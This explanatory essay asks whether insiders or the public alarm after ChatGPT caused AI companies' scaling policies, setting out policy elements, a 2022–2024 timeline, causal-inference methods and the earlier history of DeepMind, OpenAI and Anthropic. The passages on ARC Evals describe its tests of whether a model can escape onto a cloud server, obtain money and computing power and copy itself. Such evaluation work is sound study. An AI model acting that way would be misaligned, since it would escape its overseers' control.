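# Safety researchers and founders as a cause of AI labs' scaling policies

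## What scaling policies are and when they appeared

A scaling policy is a document in which an AI company ties the training or release of stronger models to tests for dangerous abilities, and promises safeguards to match what the tests find. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

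No law required the three companies to write these documents. Other companies adopted the practice later. Sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies of this kind. In the December 2025 update of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one. The policies have changed considerably since they first appeared, and the dispute over causes concerns the first versions. Anthropic lists versions of its policy from 1.0, effective 19 September 2023, to 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, with a complete rewrite in February 2026.

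### The companies and the people

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn to read and write from vast amounts of text. Dario Amodei is its co-founder and chief executive. Several of its founding members had led the training of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

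ARC Evals was the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Beth Barnes ran the team, with advice from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was then ARC's chief executive, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. On its old home page, ARC Evals named Anthropic and OpenAI as partners and described its main test, which was whether a model could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The team called this autonomous replication.

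According to METR's list of posts, the team announced on 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic's policy took effect, that it would leave ARC. It took the name METR on 4 December. Barnes has stayed with the team throughout, and Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, introduces her as its co-founder and head of research.

### The five parts of a policy

ARC Evals gave its own account of what such a policy should contain on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's came out, in a post now known as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. The team used "scaling" broadly. The word covers larger training runs, but also better tools, prompts and fine-tuning, or anything else that takes a system's abilities beyond what people have seen before. A developer with an RSP specifies what level of ability it can handle safely with its present protections, and when going further would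 be too dangerous. The team listed five parts:

- Limits: the developer names the observations about a model that would make further scaling unsafe, or possibly unsafe. A stated level of dangerous ability of this sort is a capability threshold.
- Protections: it identifies which of its present safeguards it needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: it describes how it will catch early warning signs that a model is nearing a limit. The tests are dangerous capability evaluations, and autonomous replication is one of the things they look for.
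- Response: it commits to pause further gains in capability if a model passes a limit and protections cannot improve quickly, and to handle any dangerous model with enough caution.
- Accountability: it explains how outsiders and other interested parties can check that it keeps its word, and how it will avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

Anthropic's first scaling policy used a series of AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covers models that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous ability, for example by giving instructions for biological weapons that are too unreliable to be useful or that a search engine would also turn up. Anthropic placed Claude at this level. ASL-3 covers models that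 substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but committed to writing the safeguards for it before any of its models reached ASL-3. Anthropic's board approved the policy, and only the board can approve changes, after consulting a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### One commitment, step by step

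*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes these policies as conditional promises. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and if necessary it will delay release or further development until it does. The paper's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky helped ARC Evals define such policies in 2023 and, as he discloses, is married to Anthropic's president.

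Few people have the expertise to make a catastrophically damaging weapon, and even fewer also want to make one. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that expertise available to any determined user. Karnofsky therefore sets the threshold at a model whose advice gives a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing such a weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, no deep experience in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

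Once a model reaches that level, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even determined users from getting the advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to reach them. Without this security, usage controls offer little protection, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

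METR worked through nearly the same example in 2023 and described what a developer should do if it falls short. If it cannot prevent users from getting help with weapons, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot secure the weights, it must protect them as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough, so a commitment about weapons can lead to a halt in development.

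It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. The most direct experiment would have novices try to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run it. Evaluators mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to replace an expert, but doing well doesn't show that it is dangerous, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. Karnofsky notes that developers can leave a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests suggest the ability is near, rather than waiting until it is plainly present.

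The three companies' first policies all contained something close to this commitment, though they differed in how tightly each company bound itself:

- Anthropic required, at ASL-3, security strong enough that attackers other than states would be unlikely to steal the weights. It also promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model that showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse when expert testers attacked it. Anthropic acknowledged that the scheme implicitly required a temporary pause in training if its models outran its safety measures.
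- OpenAI graded models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four categories of risk, one of them covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and develop further only those that scored "high" or below.
- Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels" and a range of possible safeguards, but reserved the choice of safeguards for each level to its own judgement, case by case. If a model got ahead of its safeguards, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or else add measures such as more precise early warning tests.

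ARC Evals (now METR) also proposed language that would, in some scenarios, let a developer keep scaling past its own limits. The developer could do so if it thought the risk from less careful rivals was unacceptably high and it had tried every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

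The team described RSPs as a first step that safety-concerned labs could take themselves, and it expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough. It revised that passage on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that the team was offering RSPs as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky agrees that, in the long run, voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

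### The order of events

The dates limit what could have caused what. Barnes was working on evaluations by the summer of 2022. She had three or four contractors and interns and was looking for up to ten more, according to *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (Barnes, 2022). They would simulate the surroundings of a text-based game while a model tried to gain money and copy itself.

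OpenAI finished training GPT-4 the following month and began recruiting outside experts to probe it, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). ARC was among the testers, and OpenAI reported that the model probably could not yet replicate on its own. The public knew nothing of GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out that autumn. ChatGPT soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025).

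Anthropic made its first public promise of a scaling policy the next spring. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organization evaluate the models' capabilities and safety. It said it was setting out its views then because people were becoming more aware of AI progress. OpenAI released GPT-4 within a week (Guzman, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, 2023).

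Two open letters came next. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's page is dated 22 March, but press coverage came a week later, with Kahn's (2023) *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100...* on 29 March. The second letter was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Altman and Hassabis among the signers, and IT Brew (2023) adds Amodei, so the heads of all three companies signed it.

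The Associated Press (2023) reported on 21 July, in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree...*, that seven companies had given the White House voluntary commitments. The White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among them. In November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit with "Responsible Capability Scaling" on its programme.

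| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July 2022 | Barnes advertises for more contractors for ARC's early evaluation work |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and starts recruiting outside testers |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic announces that it plans to make capability-threshold commitments |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute dates its pause letter; press coverage follows on 29 March |
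| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety releases the statement on extinction risk |
| 21 July 2023 | White House announces seven companies' voluntary commitments |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic puts its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, still under the name ARC Evals, publishes its general account of RSPs |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
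| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |

### Two explanations

These dates are consistent with opposite explanations of the policies. One is that public attention led companies to write them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed millions of people what language models could do, and worries about AI running out of control intensified, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press when the extinction statement came out. Scientists signed letters, officials began asking companies for commitments, and in this account the companies wrote scaling policies to reassure the public, satisfy governments or get ahead of regulation.

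The rival explanation is that the policies came from insiders, namely the founders, leaders and safety staff of the AI companies and the outside evaluators close to them. These people feared a catastrophe from advanced AI before ChatGPT, and some were already building the tests that the policies would rely on. On this view, they would have produced such policies even without public attention. Both explanations could also be partly right, with insiders supplying the idea and its content, and the public alarm of 2023 determining when the policies appeared, how many companies adopted them and how strict they were.

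## What it would mean for insiders to be an independent cause

If insiders were an independent cause, they would have produced scaling policies even if ChatGPT had not become popular and no official had asked AI companies for promises in 2023. Nobody can observe that version of 2023, but if the claim is true, there should be evidence for it in what actually happened that year. Working out what would count as evidence takes some care.

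Here, "the surge" means the public attention and political alarm that followed ChatGPT's release. Insiders were an independent cause of the policies, or of some stated part of them, if their fears, ideas and positions helped bring that part about and would have brought it about without the surge. Insiders could meet this definition and still have needed money, a willing board and models strong enough to worry about. They could also meet it even if somebody else would have written similar policies in their place.

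### Causes as parts of a sufficient set

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, discusses a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. He concludes that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for a fire. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, because nothing would have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. Neither the short circuit nor the whole set was necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one under other conditions. Mackie calls such a part an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

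A is an INUS condition of P when "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the rest of the set, and Y for every other route to P. People who say that A caused P usually also mean that A and X were both present, and that the routes in Y that don't include A were absent.

For the scaling policies, let A be the insiders. They are an independent cause if the X that completed their set in 2023 did not include the surge. If X did include it, insiders and surge were both causes and neither would have managed without the other. There are four possibilities:

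| Causal structure | Remove the surge | Remove the insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Only the insiders' set was complete | Policies appear | No policies |
| Insiders and surge needed each other | No policies | No policies |
| Each had a complete set of its own | Policies appear | Policies appear |
| Only the surge's set was complete | No policies | Policies appear |

Insiders can be an independent cause of scaling policies where labs adopt them without the surge, and are a necessary cause where labs don't adopt them without insiders. People often confuse the two. If the policies required both insiders and the surge, then insiders were a necessary cause but not an independent one.

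The result is overdetermined if each had a complete set of its own. In Mackie's examples, lightning and a tramp's cigarette set a barn alight at the same moment, and two bullets from a firing squad pierce a man's heart at once. Neither bullet was needed, and Mackie admits that the ordinary word "cause" does not apply clearly to such cases. The definition above still counts the insiders as a cause here, because their set was complete.

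A cause held in reserve is different because it did not produce the actual result. In another of Mackie's cases, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but the head of their criminal organisation would have sent others if they had not. Smith and Jones still caused the crime. Likewise, public pressure might have produced the policies of 2023, while safety staff would otherwise have pushed through something similar by the end of 2024. In that case, policies would have appeared even without the surge, but insiders did not cause the ones that exist. So showing that policies would have appeared without the surge is not enough to show that insiders caused them. That also requires tracing the actual course of events, as Mackie's investigators trace the course of the fire.

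Two people can disagree about the cause of the policies simply because they are asking different questions. Mackie gives the example of asking what caused a man's skin cancer. A dose of radiation is a fair answer if the question is why he developed it now and not earlier. But if the question is why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, radiation cannot be the answer, because all of them had it. Similarly, the founders' fears are a poor explanation of why Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and not a year earlier, if they had held those fears all along. Something must have changed, and the surge is a candidate. But the surge is a poor explanation of why these three companies had policies by May 2024 when other developers, who saw the same headlines, did not, although the public and officials did pay the most attention to the companies with the strongest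 models.

### Enabling conditions and policy windows

A common compromise is that insiders caused the policies and the surge merely enabled them. *What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009) similarly distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which make cases turn out differently once those constraints are loosened. On this reading, the surge made it easier for a company to say publicly that its products might become dangerous, but somebody still had to choose capability thresholds as the response rather than, for example, a charter of ethical principles.

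But one event can both enable and produce an outcome. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (García-Montoya and Mahoney, 2019) treats these as two aspects of any causal event. A public mood that makes talk of catastrophe respectable enables a policy, but an official who telephones a company and asks for one does more than enable it.

The term "enabling" is also ambiguous. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, lists "enabling conditions" as another name for things that activate or magnify a cause. Sunshine makes grass grow only if some rain falls, but it makes grass grow more if the soil is fertilised. If the surge was like rain, insiders would not have produced the policies without it and were not an independent cause of the policies' existence. If it was like fertiliser, insiders were an independent cause, and the surge affected only the policies' timing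 or extent. Van Evera adds that one can also say that rain makes grass grow, provided there is sunshine. Calling the surge an enabling condition therefore does not show that it mattered less than the insiders did.

The political scientist John Kingdon had a more detailed account of how prepared ideas and sudden attention meet. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon saw three separate streams: attention to problems, the slow development of solutions, and the willingness of politicians to act. Major change needs all three to come together in a brief "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone has used them. Attention can jump from one problem to another overnight, but a workable solution takes much longer to develop, so advocates prepare solutions ahead of time and, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their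 solutions at hand".

Treating ARC Evals as Kingdon's waiting advocates and the surge as their policy window may be a poor fit, because Kingdon was describing the US federal government, where the people who work out solutions usually lack the power to adopt them. A founder who believes in scaling policies and runs the company may not need a window. Still, there is some basis for applying the theory to a company, since DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis trace it back to a model of how organisations make choices in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. They also report complaints that scholars use its terms loosely. Calling 2023 a policy window in any strict sense would require evidence that the companies were not ready to adopt the idea before the window opened.

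### Five outcomes

"Why did the scaling policies happen?" covers at least five outcomes, and one cause can explain some of them and not others.

- Existence: at least one leading company published a scaling policy. Nobody can refute the claim that some company would have done so eventually, so the claim needs a deadline. The end of 2024 seems fair.
- Content: the policies have thresholds, tests, matching safeguards and the possibility of a halt, where they might have been lists of principles.
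- Timing: the first came out in September 2023, and not in 2022 or 2025.
- Spread: three companies had policies within eight months and sixteen had pledged to write them, when Anthropic might have remained alone.
- Strength: a policy can bind tightly or loosely, depending on whether it fixes a point at which work stops, who may change it, and whether the company keeps to it when that is expensive.

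A policy's content, timing and spread can have different causes. In an invented case, an engineer writes an inspection standard for bridges and gives it to her city's works department, which files it. Two years later a bridge collapses in another state. Within months her city adopts the standard and forty others copy it, most of them removing the clause that automatically closes a failing bridge. The engineer explains nearly all of the content, the collapse explains the date and much of the spread, and money probably explains why most cities removed the clause. Whether the engineer was an independent cause of her own city's adopting a standard depends on whether the department had meant to act on it before the collapse, which the case doesn't specify.

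Kingdon expected ideas to change before they were adopted. Cairney and Zahariadis describe "softening", in which advocates adjust a proposal, often slimming it down, until it is technically workable and its costs are tolerable. So an idea may come wholly from insiders while the strength of the published policy reflects what the company was willing to accept.

### Three imaginary versions of 2023

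García-Montoya and Mahoney propose a method for thought experiments about single cases. To judge whether a cause was necessary, a researcher imagines that only the cause had been different, then looks for the smallest further change to history that would still produce the outcome. The larger that change has to be, the more necessary the cause. To judge whether a cause was sufficient, the researcher holds it fixed and considers how much of its surroundings would have to change to prevent the outcome.

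#### 2023 without the surge

To consider whether the insiders were sufficient, we can imagine that OpenAI never released ChatGPT, but that the insiders, ARC Evals and the early testing of GPT-4 were all still there. The insider explanation implies that at least Anthropic would still have published a policy, recognisably similar to its actual one, by the end of 2024. It implies less about whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have followed, since they might have felt no need to.

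But GPT-4 would probably have caused a surge of its own when it came out in March 2023. Holding back ChatGPT would therefore only delay the surge by some months, and keeping the public calm until the end of 2024 would require a much bigger change to history. Removing the surge without changing the insiders is also hard, because some of them contributed to it. The heads of all three companies signed the statement on extinction risk. This fits Kingdon's view that advocates with a solution may encourage attention to the problem as well as wait for it.

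#### The surge without ARC Evals or safety-minded founders

Testing whether insiders were necessary takes two thought experiments. The first removes ARC Evals, a small change because its evaluation work involved only a handful of people in the summer of 2022. The second removes the founders' fears, which is a huge change because it isn't clear that Anthropic would exist without them.

Without these insiders, companies under public pressure would probably still have published something about safety, but it is doubtful that it would have included thresholds that trigger a halt. The voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023 are the closest available record of what companies promise when officials ask. They are an imperfect guide, since safety staff at some of the same companies may have contributed to them.

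#### Insiders and surge, but a much weaker GPT-4

Suppose GPT-4 had been barely better than the model before it. Some alarm would still have arisen, because ChatGPT became popular before the public knew anything about GPT-4, but perhaps not enough to produce an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Insiders would have kept their long-term fears but might have seen less reason to hurry.

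If the policies disappear from this version of 2023, then the models' ability caused some of what both explanations tend to attribute to people. Van Evera warns about such cases with the example of mittens and snow blowers, whose monthly sales rise and fall together because winter drives both. GPT-4 may have been a common cause of this kind, worrying insiders and alarming the public at about the same time. In that case, insiders could still be independent of the surge. They would not be independent of the technology, but the definition doesn't require that.

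### How much a piece of evidence can prove

Historians and political scientists who study a single case cannot rerun it, so they ask what each explanation predicts about the record. Van Evera grades a prediction on two scales. It is certain if it must come true should the explanation be right, and unique if no other known explanation makes it. Combining the two gives four kinds of test:

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | A possible test of the insider explanation |
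|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Slight support | The explanation is dead | The idea of capability thresholds is older than the surge |
| Smoking gun | Strong support | Little harm | A company planned, before the surge, to adopt such a policy |
| Doubly decisive | Strong support, and rivals fall | The explanation is dead | Complete minutes show why the board approved the policy |
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight harm | An insider recalls years later that the surge made no difference |

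Van Evera's example of a hoop test is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. An accused who was elsewhere is innocent, but having been in the state proves very little.

Which kind of test a piece of evidence provides often depends on what one assumes. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which one suspect, Simpson, looks too timid to have shattered a man's skull. Simpson fails a hoop test and is ruled out if timid people never do such things, but if they occasionally do, his manner is only a straw in the wind, which weakens the case against him slightly. The same applies to when the idea of thresholds first appeared. An evaluator working on GPT-4 in February 2023 could have thought of thresholds without being prompted by the headlines. If that is possible, a late date weakens the insider explanation but doesn't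 rule it out.

Missing documents raise a similar problem. Some historians hold that American leaders conspired to start the war of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines, while others reply that no diary or archive mentions a plot. Van Evera points out that this absence is strong evidence against a plot only if conspirators would have written the plan down. AI companies write things down but publish little of it, so a gap in the public record is weak evidence that nothing happened.

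Collier's table also assumes that when one explanation passes a test, its rivals are weakened. This holds when only one explanation can be true, as when only one suspect committed a murder. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations need not exclude each other. For example, proof that insiders wrote a policy's thresholds does not weaken the view that the public determined its date.

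### A worked example with invented numbers

Bennett, writing in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), notes that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the mathematics of revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio. To get it, divide the probability of finding a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true by the probability of finding it if the rival hypothesis is true. Then

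odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

In a hoop test, the evidence is almost certain to turn up if the hypothesis is true. A smoking gun is evidence that would hardly ever turn up if the hypothesis were false.

Suppose someone finds a draft from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, that sets capability thresholds and calls for a halt if safeguards fall behind. The draft and all the numbers that follow are imaginary.

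If the thresholds in the published policies came from insiders' earlier work, the chance of finding a matching draft from before the surge might be 60 percent, allowing for lost files and closed archives. If people devised the thresholds in response to the surge, such a match would be a coincidence, with a chance of perhaps 3 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.03 = 20. Given such a draft, a reader who began at even odds should put the odds that the content came from insiders at 20 to 1, or about 95 percent.

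The next question is whether the policy would have come out in autumn 2023 without the surge. If it would have, the chance of finding the draft might be 55 percent. If insiders would have taken another year or two without the surge, the draft could still have existed before it, so the chance might be 50 percent. The ratio is 0.55 / 0.50 = 1.1, which moves the same reader from 50 percent to about 52. If the draft had lain untouched for two years before the surge, the ratio might even drop below one, because the delay would suggest that insiders were getting nowhere by themselves. A publication schedule that a company fixed before the surge would be much stronger evidence than any number of early drafts that insiders would have published at that time anyway.

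Weak evidence can add up. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 32. But five recollections from colleagues who have told one another the story for years aren't independent, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

### The insider argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for insiders as an independent cause runs as follows:

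1. Prior belief: before 30 November 2022, founders, leaders or safety staff at the companies believed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Prior idea: before the surge, some of them, or evaluators close to them, had worked out the main elements of a scaling policy.
3. A channel into the companies: these people had posts, contracts or relationships through which the idea could reach those who decide.
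4. An internal trigger: something other than public attention gave insiders a reason to act in 2023. Seeing GPT-4 before the public did is the obvious candidate.
5. Action without outside pressure: at least one company moved towards a policy before outside pressure could have pushed it, or went further than anyone outside was demanding.

The five outcomes depend on different premises. The premises about belief, idea and channel together make a good case that insiders explain the policies' content. Explaining why the policies exist also requires the premise about action. Explaining their timing requires an internal trigger, because the other premises alone would fit a policy in late 2024 just as well. To explain their spread, the argument has to hold for each company separately, because a channel into Anthropic doesn't provide one into Google DeepMind, although a company might also have copied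 a rival's policy. Explaining their strength requires the most from the premise about action, which would have to hold even where caution hurt the company.

A conclusion that depends on five plausible premises can look more certain than it is. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the premises are connected, since people who feared a catastrophe were more likely to think up safeguards against one, so the real figure should be higher.

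The premise about action is the hardest to establish. It refers to steps that someone could date and compare with what outsiders were demanding, because the wording "the companies would have acted without outside pressure" would repeat the conclusion. But a company may also move early because it expects regulation and hopes to shape it, a motive known as regulatory pre-emption. An early date alone cannot distinguish that motive from a founder's fear of catastrophe, so one also needs evidence of the reasons people gave each other at the time.

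## Risk beliefs and safety commitments at the labs before 2023

Founders of all three companies were worried about advanced AI well before ChatGPT came out, so the first premise of the insider argument holds. It is less clear how far they had turned those worries into anything like a scaling policy. The evidence consists of private fears, mission statements and a very few real promises, which don't all count equally.

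A commitment, in the sense used here, is a rule with a trigger that anyone can check and a consequence that follows from it. Scaling policies are attempts to write such rules for AI models. A ferry company makes a commitment if it rules that no ferry leaves port when the forecast wind exceeds 50 knots. The owner may also believe that storms sink ferries, and may announce the principle that passengers' safety comes first, but a captain couldn't use either to decide whether to sail on a windy day. If the owner just keeps a ferry in port one stormy night, the fear is probably sincere, but passengers still have no promise about the next storm.

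### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, spoke publicly about AI risk before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2011 interview, as TIME recounts, he gave a 50 percent chance that someone would create human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He also ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. When asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate.

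Legg thought work on these risks needed much more money, but he saw culture as the main obstacle. He expected the subject to stay on the fringe until progress in AI made people take human-level machines seriously. He also feared that by then large companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race. So at least one insider expected wider attention, twelve years before it came, to change how people treated the risk, though not necessarily for the better.

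The evidence on Hassabis is less direct and comes from a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers of powerful AI by gathering the best developers in a single team, and Mallaby describes him imagining elite scientists in a secluded research centre. This is a historian's later reconstruction rather than a dated statement, though it fits Hassabis's sharing of DeepMind's plans with potential rivals in 2015.

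After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Suleyman publicly called existential risk a distraction from the core questions of ethics and safety, and compared AI to washing machines and tractors, which people control. Yet according to the *Book review*, he was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google into accepting an ethics and safety board. Because the board's strongest advocate was concerned with other harms, the founders' demand for it is poor evidence that they shared a fear of extinction.

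DeepMind's ethics board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman among the guests. According to Mallaby, the two men used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans to "double-cross" Hassabis by helping to found OpenAI. DeepMind later had an Institutional Review Committee to oversee its human rights policy. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* credits the committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither body had a published rule for which capabilities in a model would make DeepMind stop building it.

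### OpenAI

Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against the company's later restructuring, quotes the email. Altman had been wondering whether anything could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he then ran, with some sort of nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

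The email is decent evidence that its writer believed AI was risky, since people don't usually wonder whether to stop a technology unless they think it is dangerous. But it gives no evidence that the writer was willing to hold back. Within a few lines, the writer moves from that worry to a plan for building AI sooner than a competitor, and a person who was mainly ambitious could have written the same email.

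#### The Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

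This has the form of a commitment, with a trigger and a serious consequence, but it would have been difficult to use. Someone would have had to decide that a rival's values were sound, that it took safety seriously, and that it had a better than 50 percent chance of building AGI within two years. The Charter doesn't specify who decides or how to test any of these conditions. By 2021 Anthropic was an obvious candidate for a safety-conscious rival, but OpenAI could easily have replied that Anthropic was nowhere near AGI, and there was no agreed measurement to show otherwise.

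The clause also did not cover the case that scaling policies were later written for. It applied only when someone else was ahead, so it would have required nothing if OpenAI had been in the lead with a model that could help terrorists make a weapon, or if the leader was reckless. The Charter also stated that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

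OpenAI's 2025 restructuring preserved the "Stop and Assist" commitment, according to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) left it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That may overstate the change, since the Charter was still on the company's website in August 2026. In place of the commitment, Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but the principle doesn't specify what would trigger this.

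#### GPT-2

OpenAI's first well-known attempt to act on such concerns came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model and release a much smaller one, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam as possible harms. None of these was a catastrophe of the kind Legg had in mind, although OpenAI did cite its Charter's prediction that safety concerns would lead it to publish less.

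The company then released larger versions step by step, an approach it called staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, this was meant to leave time between releases to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. In May, OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters to the public and gave the two larger ones to selected partners in AI and security. It released the 774-million-parameter version to the public in August. At that point it planned to publish the full model too, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the August version changed its mind, and it did so in November.

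The August plan came close to a conditional commitment, and the evidence that OpenAI gathered shows what it lacked:

- Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The 355-million version (OpenAI's corrected count for the May model) scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small last step as a reason to release.
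- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, among them white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company judged too low to rely on alone.
- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

OpenAI released the model even though two of these findings were worrying, and that may well have been the right decision. But it had never set a credibility score or a detection rate that would keep GPT-2 private, so no result could have required it to withhold the model. If it had announced in February that it would withhold any model scoring above 6.8 for credibility, the Cornell survey would have worked like the evaluations in a scaling policy, and the full model would have failed.

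EFF, a digital rights group, objected at the time that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of general risks, not a rigorous analysis that other researchers could study. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended OpenAI's approach as practice. He argued that if the field ever built AGI, it would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and someone had to create them.

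Clark and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei wrote the original announcement with four others, and all three later co-founded Anthropic. GPT-2's staged release may have influenced Anthropic's scaling policy, but it restricted only who could use the finished model and did not slow training. In 2026, Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them.

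### Anthropic

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on safety before they left OpenAI. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023), which one of them submitted to the US Senate, cites a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. In the paper's method, a person compares two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward used to train the system. Dario Amodei wrote the paper with Legg, Paul Christiano and others, so future leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ARC were working on the same problem five years before ChatGPT.

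The paper is imperfect evidence of fear because the method also makes language models more useful and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people in AI safety often debate whether it "really" was safety research. Anthropic says it was, because later safety techniques built on it.

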